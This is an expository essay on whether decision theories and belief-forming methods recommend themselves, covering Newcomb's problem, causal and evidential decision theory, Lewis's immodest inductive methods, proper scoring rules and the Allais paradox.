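# Self-recommending decision theories and whether endorsing itself shows a theory to be correct

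## What does it mean for a decision theory to recommend itself?

A decision theory is a rule that sorts an agent's options into permissible and impermissible ones, based on how likely the agent thinks various things are and how much the agent cares about them. People mostly apply such rules to ordinary choices, like whether to take an umbrella, but they can also apply a theory to the choice of which decision theory to use. A theory is self-recommending if using it is permissible by its own standard, and self-undermining if it is not.

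We ask whether a decision theory recommends itself because the obvious way to compare decision theories is circular. A decision theory takes a person's ends as they are, good or bad, and concerns only the means to them. So it seems natural to judge the theory as a means, by whether the people who use it get more of what they want. But a rule that does badly in one situation may do well in ten others, and weighing good results in some situations against bad results in others is the job of a decision theory.

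Anyone who grades decision theories by averaging over all the situations one might meet has already adopted expected utility theory as the standard, as Pettigrew pointed out in *Self-recommending decision theories* (2022). This is because an average is an expectation in which every situation has the same probability. Averaging is therefore not neutral, and a grader who cared only about worst cases would grade the theories differently. In *Immodest Inductive Methods*, Lewis (1971) found the same circularity in methods of forming beliefs from evidence. He compared it to consumer magazines publishing rankings of consumer magazines, which are no use to a reader who hasn't already settled on a magazine.

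Lin observes in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide* that choosing how to make a decision is itself a decision, which also has to be made somehow. This leads to a regress, although in daily life people stop somewhere. Self-recommendation doesn't explain why stopping is rational, but it does make one step of the regress harmless, because an agent who uses a self-recommending rule to choose how to decide will choose that same rule.

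A more modest version of the original plan is still possible. We can compare each theory with its rivals by that theory's own standard rather than a neutral one. If a theory ranks below a rival on this test, its defenders can't object that the standard came from outside the theory.

### Credences, utilities and expected utility

A decision problem is a set of available options. Decision theorists describe one by listing the states of the world that affect how the options turn out, then giving each option a utility in each state, which is a number measuring how much the agent values that outcome. The agent's credence in a state is their degree of belief in it, from 0 to 1. In *On choosing how to choose*, Pettigrew (2023) uses the example of a patient who has one of two illnesses and can take one of two medicines. The patient's present condition has utility 3. Medicine 1 nearly cures Illness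 1 and does nothing for Illness 2, while Medicine 2 completely cures Illness 2 but makes Illness 1 worse.

| | Illness 1 (credence 0.4) | Illness 2 (credence 0.6) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine 1 | 9 | 3 | 5.4 |
| Medicine 2 | 0 | 10 | 6 |

The last column is the average of each row, weighted by the credences. For Medicine 1 that is 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.4, and for Medicine 2 it is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6. In general, for an option *o*, states *s*₁ to *sₙ* and credences *P*:

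EU(*o*) = *P*(*s*₁) × *o*(*s*₁) + … + *P*(*sₙ*) × *o*(*sₙ*)

Expected utility theory permits an option if and only if no available alternative has a higher expected utility. This patient should therefore take Medicine 2. If the credence in Illness 1 rose to 0.4375, the two medicines would tie at 5.625 and the theory would permit either.

Other theories use the same table differently. Maximin, for instance, does not use the credences and requires the option whose worst outcome is best, which is Medicine 1 (3 at worst, against 0).

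All this assumes that the patient's choice is independent of which illness the patient has, as in Leonard Savage's classic version of expected utility theory. If the choice and the state of the world are connected, "expected utility" can mean two different things.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard example of such a connection comes from the physicist William Newcomb and was published by Robert Nozick in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take just the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted one-boxing. The agent knows all of this.

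| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theory (EDT) directs the agent to choose the option it would be most glad to learn it had chosen. It evaluates each option using the probability of each state *given* that the agent takes that option. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever option people choose, and count utility in dollars. Given one-boxing, the million is there with probability 0.99, so the expected utility is 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000. Given two-boxing, it is 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000. So EDT requires one-boxing. With these payoffs, EDT favours one-boxing whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

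According to causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the option whose causal effects are best in expectation. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has already acted, and nothing the agent does now can add or remove the million. The agent therefore uses the same credence *q* that the money is there to evaluate both options. One-boxing has an expected value of *q* × 1,000,000, and two-boxing has that value plus 1,000. So CDT requires two-boxing, however accurate the predictor is.

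In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) presents evidential and causal decision theory as sharing a formula and differing only in the probabilities they use in it. The two theories usually recommend the same act. For example, studying for an exam is evidence of a better result because it causes one, so both recommend studying. They disagree when an act is evidence of something good but does nothing to cause it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives more realistic cases with this structure, in which a medical condition and an attractive habit have a common cause but neither causes the other.

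A test of self-recommendation uses a decision theory's own ranking of itself and its rivals. The challenge "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" instead scores theories by how much their users earn. Some evidential decision theorists put this challenge to their opponents because they can expect to leave Newcomb's problem much richer. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, argues that this standard doesn't vindicate evidential decision theory in the end, because the theory's success does not generalise beyond such cases.

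### Where the question came from

Lewis asked whether methods of forming beliefs recommend themselves, and called a method immodest if, by its own estimate, it is at least as accurate as any rival. Brian Skyrms applied the idea to decision theory in 1982, in a passage that Meacham quotes. Skyrms called a sequence of decision problems a "world" and treated choosing one rule for the whole sequence as a further decision problem, in which some rules would recommend themselves and others would recommend a competitor. Meacham made this precise by comparing complete plans of action, and found that CDT and EDT each fail to recommend themselves in some cases. When Pettigrew arrived at the idea in his 2022 post, he apparently knew of no developed version, and he asked readers where to find one. *Choosing How to Choose* (Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek 2025) is the fullest treatment so far, and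 applies the test to theories that depart from expected utility theory in how they handle risk or imprecise belief.

These writers did not all have the same choice in mind. "Which decision theory should I use?" can be about what to pick, what sort of person to be in front of others, or what to turn oneself into. A theory can do well on one of these and badly on another.

### Choosing what to pick

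An investor might leave instructions for a stockbroker without knowing which stocks will be on offer. The instructions amount to a picking strategy, a plan that names one option for every decision problem the agent might face. Pettigrew and colleagues hold that, for a given decision problem and state of the world, the plan is worth as much as the option it picks is worth in that state.

For example, suppose the patient's pharmacy is equally likely to have both medicines or to be shut, in which case the patient stays at 3. The strategy of picking Medicine 2 is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5, and the strategy of picking Medicine 1 is worth 0.5 × 5.4 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.2. The order is the same as before, so expected utility theory endorses the pick that it would require at the counter. With some theories that give extra weight to risk, adding a chance of an unrelated outcome can reverse the order.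 Someone who holds such a theory would want the stockbroker to do what the theory forbids the investor to do in person. Pettigrew asks in a lecture handout, *Choosing from a point of view* (2025), whether you would be happy for someone who uses your own theory to choose on your behalf.

In this version, strategies differ only in which options they pick. Adopting a strategy neither affects nor provides evidence about which problems the agent will face or what the options are worth. The agent always follows the strategy without error, and doing so uses no resources. If a theory still ranks another strategy above its own, it can only be because of the options each one picks.

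### Choosing a disposition that others can detect

Now suppose that someone reacts to the kind of chooser the agent is, as the predictor in Newcomb's problem does. Before the predictor makes a forecast, a causal decision theorist finds a pill that turns people into one-boxers. Taking it causes the predictor to expect one-boxing, and so to fill the box. With a 99% accurate predictor, a one-boxer can expect $990,000 and a two-boxer $11,000, so CDT itself recommends buying the pill at any price below $979,000.

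CDT still recommends taking both boxes here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how a causal decision theorist can consider it rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box but irrational to one-box. The disposition earns money because the predictor responds to it. If the boxes are already full or empty when the agent chooses a strategy, the predictor cannot respond to that choice, and CDT again ranks the two-boxing strategy $1,000 higher. So CDT endorses its own choice when only that choice is at stake, but rejects its own disposition to two-box when the predictor responds to it.

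Pettigrew and colleagues accept the point about the pill but distinguish it from their own cases, because the pill gives the agent a better decision problem, not just a better choice within the same one. It is less clear whether any theory avoids undermining itself when acts and states are connected. The 2023 draft left CDT and EDT for future work, and the lecture handout raises the worry that every available theory undermines itself in such cases.

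### Choosing a successor

An agent might also be able to rewrite its own way of choosing, or build something that will choose in its place. The rule it would install is its successor theory. The agent evaluates the installation with the theory it has at the time, so timing matters. Meacham considers a predictor who makes the forecast before the agent is born. No commitment the agent makes can causally influence that forecast, so a causal decision theorist with perfect powers of commitment would still take both boxes and end up with $1,000. If the same person expects a different predictor to make a forecast next week, they have good reason to commit to one-boxing for that occasion. The rule that CDT favours installing therefore treats predictions differently depending on when they were made, and it is neither CDT nor EDT.

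A rewrite can also help when nobody is predicting anything. In a case that Meacham takes from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, worth 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on to Eve, and offers them to her one after another within two minutes. If she accepts infinitely many, she loses her place in Eden, which is worth 10 to her. Taking each piece makes her better off whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and finishes at −9. If she could bind herself beforehand (irrevocably commit to a later course of action), CDT would have her bind herself to taking some finite number of pieces, and she would keep both Eden and most of the apple.

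Meacham argues that CDT passes here when binding is available, because CDT itself prescribes binding and no rival rule would bring Eve a better result. But if the question is which rule will govern Eve's choices from the second piece onward, CDT has replaced itself, since the new Eve eventually turns down a piece that CDT, applied at that moment, would recommend taking. I don't think either description is mistaken. They differ over whether "using the theory" means following it once, at the start, or continuing to follow it.

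A theory sometimes fails to recommend itself because of a flaw in the agent rather than in the theory, and a fair test has to exclude such cases. Meacham's examples include someone who knows that a coin landed heads but will have forgotten it by the time the betting opens, and an alcoholic who would enjoy an evening at the bar without drinking but expects to give in. Nearly any theory gives both of them reason to prefer a fixed plan to their own later judgement. Meacham therefore considers only agents who expect that they will revise their credences in the standard way as they learn, keep the same utilities, and almost certainly follow the rule.

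### Necessary or sufficient?

Pettigrew and colleagues hold that a decision theory that doesn't recommend itself cannot be correct, because it could hardly be irrational to choose in line with the true theory of rational choice. Lewis held something similar about methods of forming beliefs. He thought that a person who really trusts a method ought to switch to a competitor if the method rates that competitor higher. Both claim that recommending itself is *necessary* for a theory to be correct.

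These authors reject the much stronger claim that passing is sufficient. A theory that permits every available act permits its own use, yet it is obviously wrong. Lewis's example, borrowed from Stephen Barker, is a fortune-teller who checks whether crystal gazing is reliable by looking into the crystal ball and sees the answer "Yes." A rule that forbids very little is unlikely to forbid itself, so passing counts for more when a theory is strict, like expected utility theory, which usually permits only one option.

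The necessity claim also comes in different strengths. Pettigrew and colleagues defend it for choices among strategies that have no causal or evidential bearing on the problems ahead. Meacham, whose cases include predictors who respond to the agent's dispositions, calls the failures of CDT and EDT only a prima facie reason to look for another rule. This caution makes sense for those cases, since a causal decision theorist can say that the money the predictor will pay is a reason to take the pill but not a reason to turn down the $1,000.

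## When does a method of forming beliefs expect itself to be the most accurate?

Lewis's question about methods of forming beliefs is easier to answer precisely than Pettigrew's question about decision theories. We can define accuracy with a formula and calculate which methods rate themselves highest, though the answer depends heavily on the formula.

### Lewis's theorem

*Immodest Inductive Methods* defines an inductive method as a function *C* that takes a hypothesis *h* and evidence *e* and returns a number from 0 to 1, written *C*(*h* | *e*). People who trust the method use that number as their credence in *h* given *e*.

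We can also use a method to estimate quantities. To estimate a racehorse's speed, we multiply each speed it might run at by the credence the method assigns to that speed, and add up the results. A method's accuracy is also a quantity that depends on what the world is like, so we can estimate it the same way. Lewis says that *C* *recommends* a method if no rival is more accurate by *C*'s estimates. A method is immodest if it recommends itself. Requiring immodesty helps us choose a method only if few methods are immodest. The number of immodest methods depends on the rivals, the measure of accuracy and the evidence, and a method can be immodest on some evidence but not on other evidence.

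Lewis tried the test on the λ-methods, a family that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had studied in 1952. Suppose an urn holds balls of *k* colours and we have drawn a sample of *s* balls, *sᵢ* of them in colour *i*. A λ-method adds a fictitious sample of λ balls, split equally among the colours, and uses the proportion in the combined sample:

credence that the next ball has colour *i* = (*sᵢ* + λ/*k*) / (*s* + λ)

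A larger λ means more caution in learning from experience. If there are two possible colours and three of the four balls drawn so far are red, the method with λ = 0 gives a credence of 0.75 that the next ball is red. With λ = 2 the credence is 4/6, or about 0.67, and with an infinite λ it stays at 0.5 whatever we draw.

Lewis took his measure of accuracy from Carnap. Imagine applying a method to every sample of some small fixed size from the urn, and using each sample to estimate the proportion of each colour in the whole urn. The method's inaccuracy is the average of the squared errors. How well a given λ does on this measure depends on how lopsided the urn is. Let *R* be the sum of the squared proportions, which is 1 if all the balls have the same colour and 1/*k* if the colours are equally common. The most accurate λ is then

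λ = (1 − *R*) / (*R* − 1/*k*)

A small λ works well when the urn is lopsided, because a small sample is then a good guide to the rest. Small samples from an evenly mixed urn are often misleading, so a large λ works better there. We don't know *R*, so we have to estimate it with whichever method we already trust.

Suppose we have drawn two balls from a very large urn with two colours, and both are red. The method with λ = 2 estimates *R* at 0.7, and 0.3/0.2 is 1.5, so it recommends the method with λ = 1.5. Repeating the calculation with that method gives λ = 1.1, and repeating it again gives about 0.79. The recommendations keep falling towards 0 and stop only there, because anyone using λ = 0 is certain that all the balls are red and so estimates *R* at 1.

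Lewis proved that, for any complete description of a sample, exactly one λ-method is immodest. Its λ is 0 if the sample is empty or all of one kind. Otherwise, its λ is positive and depends on the population and the sample.

This would solve Carnap's problem of which λ to choose, except that λ = 0 is a terrible choice. After a single red ball, it gives credence (1 + 0)/(1 + 0) = 1 that the next ball is red, whereas λ = 2 gives 2/3. With no evidence, it makes us certain that any two balls have the same colour. If only immodest λ-methods are acceptable, then people with an empty or uniform sample have no acceptable method.

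Lewis still wanted to keep the requirement of immodesty. He suggested either considering a wider family of methods or measuring accuracy differently. He preferred the second option because Carnap had not argued for the measure he used.

### Spielman's correction

Spielman (1972), in *Lewis on Immodest Inductive Models*, replied that the theorem rests on a conceptual error. His correction is that when we estimate a method's accuracy on some evidence, we should disregard its accuracy in circumstances that the evidence rules out. Once we make this correction, he argued, every admissible λ-method is immodest, and Lewis's criterion is useless for choosing between them. In *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty* (1974), Lewis called the correction a remedy. He had considered a similar change in 1971, but thought it would still leave λ = 0 as the only immodest method for someone with no evidence.

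The urn with two red balls shows why the correction matters. Carnap's measure tests a method on samples from anywhere in the urn, including samples without the two balls we have seen. Knowing about those balls, we expect the urn to be lopsided, so we would advise someone who had not seen them to generalize from their sample more quickly. But we will always have that evidence when we use the method. If we count only the samples that contain both red balls, a person who trusts λ = 2 expects its estimates to have the smallest squared errors, and so has no reason to switch.

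With this change in the measure of accuracy, every λ-method is immodest, where before only one was. Spielman is right that we then can't use immodesty to choose λ, but the correction removes Lewis's worry that the requirement would leave some people with no acceptable method. Every λ-method now meets the requirement because of a property of squared error.

### Strictly proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a credence, depending on whether the proposition turns out to be true. Suppose you are 0.7 confident that it will rain, and you wonder how accurate some other credence *q* would be. One natural penalty is the squared distance from the truth, (1 − *q*)² if it rains and *q*² if it doesn't. Another is the plain distance, 1 − *q* if it rains and *q* if it doesn't. By your own credence, the expected penalties are:

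expected squared error = 0.7(1 − *q*)² + 0.3*q*²

expected absolute error = 0.7(1 − *q*) + 0.3*q* = 0.7 − 0.4*q*

| Credence *q* | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Suppose you are 70% confident that it will rain, and let *q* be the confidence whose accuracy you are assessing. The expected squared error is 0.21 + (*q* − 0.7)², which is lowest when *q* is 0.7. The expected absolute error keeps falling until *q* reaches 1. If you measure accuracy by absolute error, you should therefore expect to be more accurate if you were certain of rain.

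A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if every probability assignment has a better expected score than any alternative, when we use that assignment to calculate the expectation. In Lewis's terms, every coherent set of credences is then immodest. Credences are coherent if they obey the laws of probability, so a coherent person's credences in a proposition and its negation add up to 1.

Absolute error gives even stranger results when there are more than two possibilities. Levinstein's *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility* (2017) describes a random draw from an urn with one red, one green and one blue ball. A credence of 1/3 in each colour has a total absolute error of 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3, whichever ball comes out. A credence of 0 in each colour has a total error of only 1, although one of the colours is bound to come up. Squared error reverses the order, giving 2/3 for the sensible credences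 and 1 for the zeros.

Squared error, which statisticians call the Brier score, and the logarithmic score are both strictly proper. The logarithmic score's penalty is the negative logarithm of the credence assigned to whatever turns out to be true. However, the straight-line distance from the truth, which is the square root of the summed squared errors, is not strictly proper.

Philosophers who appeal to accuracy to justify the laws of probability rely on strict propriety. According to a theorem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) traces to Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, if the score is continuous and strictly proper, then for any incoherent credences there are coherent ones that are more accurate in every possible state of the world. For example, someone with a credence of 0.6 in a proposition and 0.6 in its negation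 has a total squared error of 0.52 whichever is true. With 0.5 in each, the error would be 0.5 either way. If someone's credences are coherent, no others are more accurate in every state.

The argument's strength depends on the reasons for measuring accuracy with a strictly proper rule. Levinstein finds it hard to justify such a rule by appeal to closeness to the truth, since absolute error, which is not strictly proper, also seems to measure closeness. He suggests asking what credences are useful for.

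### Deriving a score from decisions

In Levinstein's example, Alice is deciding whether to take an umbrella. If she takes it, her utility is −1 if it rains and −2 if it stays dry. If she leaves it, her utility is −4 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. Taking it has the higher expected utility if and only if her credence in rain is above 0.4, so she makes the same choice whether her credence is 0.5 or 0.9. If we scored her credences only by how well this decision turns out, she would expect no other credence to do better than her own, but she would expect many to do equally well.

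The ties disappear if Alice might face a decision with any threshold. Suppose someone will offer her a ticket that pays 1 if it rains and nothing otherwise, at a price *t* that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If she acts on a credence of *q*, she buys the ticket whenever the price is below *q*. Suppose her actual credence is *p*. The ticket is then worth *p* to her, so buying it at price *t* brings an expected gain of *p* − *t*. Adding up these gains over all the prices at which she would buy gives

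value of acting on *q* = ∫₀^*q* (*p* − *t*) d*t* = *pq* − *q*²/2

The bet's expected value is highest at *q* = *p*. If Alice is 0.7 confident of rain, acting on 0.7 is worth 0.245 to her. Acting on 0.5 is worth 0.225, because she would turn down some tickets priced below 0.7, and acting on 1 is worth 0.2, because she would pay more than 0.7 for some tickets. In general, acting on *q* instead of *p* lowers her expected value by (*p* − *q*)²/2. This is half the increase in her expected squared error, so a bet at a random price gives the Brier score up to a constant factor.

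Mark Schervish proved a much more general version in 1989, and Levinstein uses it to explain why there are so many proper scores. Let *m*(*t*) be the weight that an agent gives to decisions with threshold *t*, which is higher if such decisions are likely or the stakes are high. The expected loss from acting on a credence of *q* is then

penalty if the proposition is true = ∫_*q*^1 (1 − *t*) *m*(*t*) d*t*

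penalty if it is false = ∫₀^*q* *t* *m*(*t*) d*t*

The first integral adds up the winnings the agent misses when the proposition is true but a low credence leads it to turn down bets. The second adds up the losses from bets that a high credence led it to accept on a false proposition. Schervish showed that the resulting score is always proper, and strictly proper if *m* is positive almost everywhere, meaning the agent doesn't rule out any range of thresholds.

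A constant *m* gives the Brier score, and *m*(*t*) = 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)) gives the logarithmic score, which puts more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1. Levinstein thinks something like the logarithmic score suits a homeowner's credence that the house will burn down, since the difference between 0.01 and 0.0001 matters a lot for buying insurance. The fit is imperfect because hardly any real decision depends on the difference between one in a million and one in ten million. For a credence about rain, the decisions that matter mostly have thresholds near the middle.

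For this result, Levinstein assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and has coherent credences, that its actions and beliefs do not affect whether the proposition is true, and that it does not value any belief for its own sake. Under these assumptions, the agent should expect to do best by acting on its own credences, even if it has not chosen a measure of accuracy in advance.

### Free evidence and how to update on it

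An immodest person, who expects their present credences to be the most accurate, can still want more evidence. They only prefer their own credences to particular alternatives. Looking something up is different, because the credence they end up with will depend on what they find.

Levinstein illustrates this with a baseball fan who wonders whether her team will win tonight. The team has a 0.75 chance of winning if Jake pitches and a 0.25 chance if he doesn't. She thinks each is equally likely, so her credence in a win is 0.5 and her expected squared error is 0.25. If she looks up who is pitching, her credence will move to 0.75 or 0.25, and her expected squared error will be 0.1875 either way. If she could buy a ticket on the game at a random price, as in Alice's case, looking first would also raise the offer's expected value to her from 0.125 to 0.15625.

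I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence never has negative expected value for someone who maximises expected utility. After learning a new fact, they can still make the same choice, and will choose differently only if the fact makes another option look better. When value is measured as accuracy by a strictly proper score, looking at the evidence has a strictly higher expected value than not looking whenever it might change one's credences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that these results can fail for people who are sensitive to risk. Catrin Campbell-Moore and Bernhard Salow showed in 2020 that considerations of accuracy sometimes require such people to turn down free evidence.

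The choice of score can also affect which evidence is worth having. Suppose the fan could instead ask a source that has a 20% chance of revealing the result of the game and otherwise tells her nothing. Under the Brier score, she should prefer to look up the pitcher, because her expected penalty is 0.1875 if she does and 0.2 if she asks the source. Under the logarithmic score, she should prefer to ask the source, because her expected penalty is about 0.55 if she does and 0.56 if she looks up the pitcher. The logarithmic score gives more weight to becoming certain.

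In 2006, Hilary Greaves and David Wallace applied immodesty to the question of how to respond to evidence. Before looking up the pitcher, the fan could adopt any plan for what to believe in response. The standard plan is to conditionalize, which means that her new credence in a win is her old credence in a win *given* what she has learned, so she moves to 0.75 or 0.25. Her expected squared error is then about 0.19. It would be 0.21 under a bolder plan of moving to 0.9 or 0.1, and would stay at 0.25 if she ignored the evidence. Greaves and Wallace proved that, with any strictly proper score, a person with coherent credences expects the plans that conditionalize, and only those, to be the most accurate.

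The theorem assumes that the person will learn for certain which one of a fixed list of mutually exclusive propositions is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a result by Miriam Schoenfield for cases where what people learn might be false or might not come from such a list. In those cases, the plan with the highest expected accuracy is to conditionalize on the fact *that one received* the evidence, rather than on the evidence itself.

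These arguments also assume that adopting a credence does not change the facts, and they can fail when it does. Causal decision theory has a similar problem when a predictor responds to the agent's disposition. In a case the encyclopedia discusses, a mind reader controls whether a proposition *X* is true. If your credences are exactly 0.8 in *X* and 0.1 in its negation, the mind reader makes *X* true, and your total squared error is 0.05. With any other credences, the mind reader makes *X* false if your credence in it is above 0.5 and true otherwise, so your error is at least 0.25. The most accurate credences are therefore 0.8 and 0.1, which are incoherent because they don't add up to 1.

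James Joyce and Pettigrew accept that incoherent credences are rational in this case, and limit the accuracy argument for coherence to cases without such interference. Jason Konek and Levinstein instead hold that different principles govern beliefs and actions, because beliefs are supposed to fit the world and actions to change it.

### Can imprecise credences be immodest?

Someone with little evidence about whether it will rain might have a credal set instead of an exact credence. A credal set is a set of probability functions, and the functions in this one give rain every probability from 0.4 to 0.6. Such a state is hard to make immodest if we measure its accuracy with a single number.

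Suppose we score precise credences by squared error, so that a credence of 0.5 in rain gets a penalty of 0.25 whether or not it rains. The range from 0.4 to 0.6 is symmetrical around 0.5, so let its penalty also be the same either way. If that penalty is more than 0.25, a precise credence of 0.5 is more accurate whatever happens, and accuracy is no reason to stay imprecise. If it is less than 0.25, the range is more accurate whatever happens, so people with a credence of 0.5 should expect the range to be more accurate than their own credence, and precise credences are no longer all immodest. If it is exactly 0.25, the two are always equally accurate, so accuracy is no reason to prefer either.

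The same argument works for ranges that are not symmetrical and for any other continuous, strictly proper score. We find the precise credence that has the same penalty as the range if it rains, and then compare their penalties if it doesn't. If the range's penalty for rain is higher than that of any precise credence, then a credence of 0 does better than the range if it rains and at least as well if it doesn't. So no single-number score can make every credence, precise or imprecise, strictly better than all its rivals when judged by that credence.

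This result does not show that imprecise credences are irrational. Their defenders can deny that one number should represent the accuracy of a credal set, or that accuracy is all that matters in a belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Conor Mayo-Wilson and Greg Wheeler argue more broadly that philosophers have not justified using numbers for the value of beliefs at all, because the usual methods for showing that numbers can represent a quantity aren't available here.

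### Is it circular to choose a proper score?

Strict propriety guarantees that coherent credences are immodest. If we choose a strictly proper score because it has this effect, we can hardly count their immodesty in their favour. Norton makes this charge against the argument from accuracy to coherence in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities*, a chapter of *The Material Theory of Induction*. He thinks the argument assumes its conclusion through the choice of score.

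Norton supports the charge by changing the exponent in the Brier score. Suppose the penalty for a credence *x* is (1 − *x*)ⁿ if the proposition is true and *x*ⁿ if it is false. These penalties also fall as credences get closer to the truth. But with three or more mutually exclusive outcomes, the argument for coherence works only if *n* is exactly 2, and fails even at 1.99 or 2.01. With 28 outcomes and an exponent of 4, a credence of 1/4 in each outcome counts as more accurate than a credence of 1/28 in each, whichever outcome occurs, even though the credences of 1/4 add up to 7. Norton concludes that the idea of accuracy alone settles very little, and that the result depends almost entirely on the choice of score.

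In the version of Joyce's 2009 defence of strict propriety set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences*, he argues that any coherent set of credences could match the objective chances. Someone who learned only that the chances had those values would be rational only if they adopted the matching credences. A legitimate measure of accuracy should therefore never lead that person to expect another set of credences to be at least as accurate as their own.

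Norton replies that this only seems innocent to people who already favour probabilities. The argument requires a score to allow coherent credences but not incoherent ones, and a score that always allows the coherent ones rules out the incoherent ones. The encyclopedia raises a similar problem. If a mischievous god told someone that a certain incoherent set of credences was the uniquely rational response to their evidence, then by parallel reasoning a legitimate score could not count those credences as inferior either. The obvious reply, that no incoherent credences could be uniquely rational, assumes what the argument was supposed to establish. Alan Hájek has also questioned whether every coherent set of credences could match the chances, since people have credences about matters that may have no chances, including the chances themselves.

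Robbie Williams and Pettigrew offer a different justification, based on Frank Ramsey's remark that if someone is always equally confident that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome, that confidence should ideally match the proportion of yellow toadstools that are. They require that among people who each give the same credence to every proposition on a list, the most accurate is the one whose credence equals the proportion of truths on the list. If two propositions out of three are true, the total squared error of giving each a credence of *q* is 2(1 − *q*)² + *q*², which is lowest at *q* = 2/3, so squared error meets the requirement. The total absolute error is 2 − *q*, which is lowest at *q* = 1, so absolute error does not. Williams and Pettigrew show that this requirement, together with continuity and the assumption that we can add up the inaccuracies of separate credences, permits exactly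 the continuous, additive, strictly proper scores.

This is a better answer to Norton because the requirement doesn't mention coherence, but it still depends on assumptions he would reject. Criticising an earlier argument of Pettigrew's, he objects to adding up inaccuracies. Five errors of 0.1 have the same total as four errors of 0.01 and one of 0.46, and he sees no reason why accuracy alone should make these equally bad. A supporter of absolute error could also deny that matching the proportion is always best.

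Levinstein avoids the charge in another way. He derives the score from the decisions that an agent expects to face, so nobody has to pick it for its effect on coherent credences. But he begins with agents who already have coherent credences and maximise expected utility, and he justifies the assumption of coherence with the traditional argument that incoherent people will accept sets of bets that are sure to lose money. His result therefore can't show a sceptic like Norton that credences must be coherent, but it gives people who already reason this way a practical reason to trust their own credences over any particular alternative, if expected utility is the right way to evaluate the bets.

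## Do expected utility theory and its risk-sensitive rivals recommend themselves?

Many critics of expected utility theory reject it because of how it treats risk. We can compare the theory with their alternatives by asking whether each recommends itself, without first settling who is right about risk.

Pettigrew and colleagues consider an agent who doesn't know which decision problem will come up or which state the world is in, and who has credences about both. The agent chooses among picking strategies. A strategy is worth whatever the option it picks turns out to be worth, so it is a gamble whose outcome depends on both the problem and the state. Any theory that can rank gambles can therefore rank strategies.

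### Why expected utility theory passes

Write *µ*(*D*) for the agent's credence that problem *D* will come up, and *s*(*D*) for the option that strategy *s* picks from it. Suppose that learning which problem has come up tells the agent nothing about the state of the world. The strategy's expected utility is then

EU(*s*) = *µ*(*D*₁) × EU(*s*(*D*₁)) + … + *µ*(*Dₙ*) × EU(*s*(*Dₙ*))

Each term depends only on what the strategy picks from one problem. The total is therefore largest when each term is largest, which happens when the strategy picks an option with the highest expected utity from every problem. Expected utility theory tells the agent to do this, so no strategy has a higher expected utility than following the theory.

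Pettigrew and colleagues also prove that no other strategies do as well. If there is some chance that the agent will face a problem from which a strategy picks a worse option, at least one term is smaller for that strategy and no other term is larger. The best strategies can differ only in how they break ties and in what they pick from problems that the agent is certain not to face.

Expected utility maximisers are therefore selective about who chooses for them. If Alice had to delegate the decision about her rain ticket before knowing its price, she would want an expected utility maximiser who shared her credence, as a similar case in Pettigrew's lecture handout shows.

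The decision problem an agent faces can be evidence about the world, as when a bookmaker who offers generous odds seems to know something. Expected utility theory still recommends itself in such cases if the agent conditionalizes on which problem has come up before choosing an option. But the proof requires that the agent's choice neither affects the state of the world nor provides evidence about it, so it doesn't cover Newcomb's problem.

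### The Allais case

In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described two choices between gambles on a lottery with 100 tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | £1m | £1m | £1m |
| 1B | £0 | £5m | £1m |
| 2A | £1m | £1m | £0 |
| 2B | £0 | £5m | £0 |

Many people prefer 1A to 1B because 1A makes them rich for certain. They also prefer 2B to 2A, because a 10% chance seems about as unlikely as an 11% chance and £5m is much more than £1m. Expected utility theory forbids this combination of preferences. Within each pair, the two gambles pay the same on tickets 12–100, so only the first eleven tickets can affect which gamble is better, and on those tickets 1A is identical to 2A and 1B to 2B. Several theories of risk aim to permit these preferences.

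Pettigrew and colleagues turn Allais's gambles into a choice between strategies. An investor tells her stockbroker which of two stocks to choose if the opportunity arises. Safe pays £1m. Risky pays £5m unless a certain company goes bust, in which case it pays nothing. Her credence that the company will go bust is 1/11. There is an 11% chance that the stockbroker will get to choose. Otherwise she receives £1m, whatever her instructions were.

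If she tells the broker to pick Risky, she has a 0.11 × 10/11 = 10% chance of £5m, a 1% chance of nothing and an 89% chance of the fallback, which is gamble 1B. Telling the broker to pick Safe gives her £1m for certain, as in 1A. If she has the preferences Allais described, she will tell the broker to pick Safe. Yet she may well prefer Risky when she considers the two stocks by themselves, since it has a 10/11 chance of paying five times as much. In that case, she wants the broker to make a choice that her theory would forbid her to make herself.

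Suppose instead that she would choose Safe in person, and that the fallback is now £0. Telling the broker to pick Safe gives her an 11% chance of £1m, as in 2A, and Risky gives her a 10% chance of £5m, as in 2B. She prefers 2B, so she again wants the broker to do the opposite of what she would do in person.

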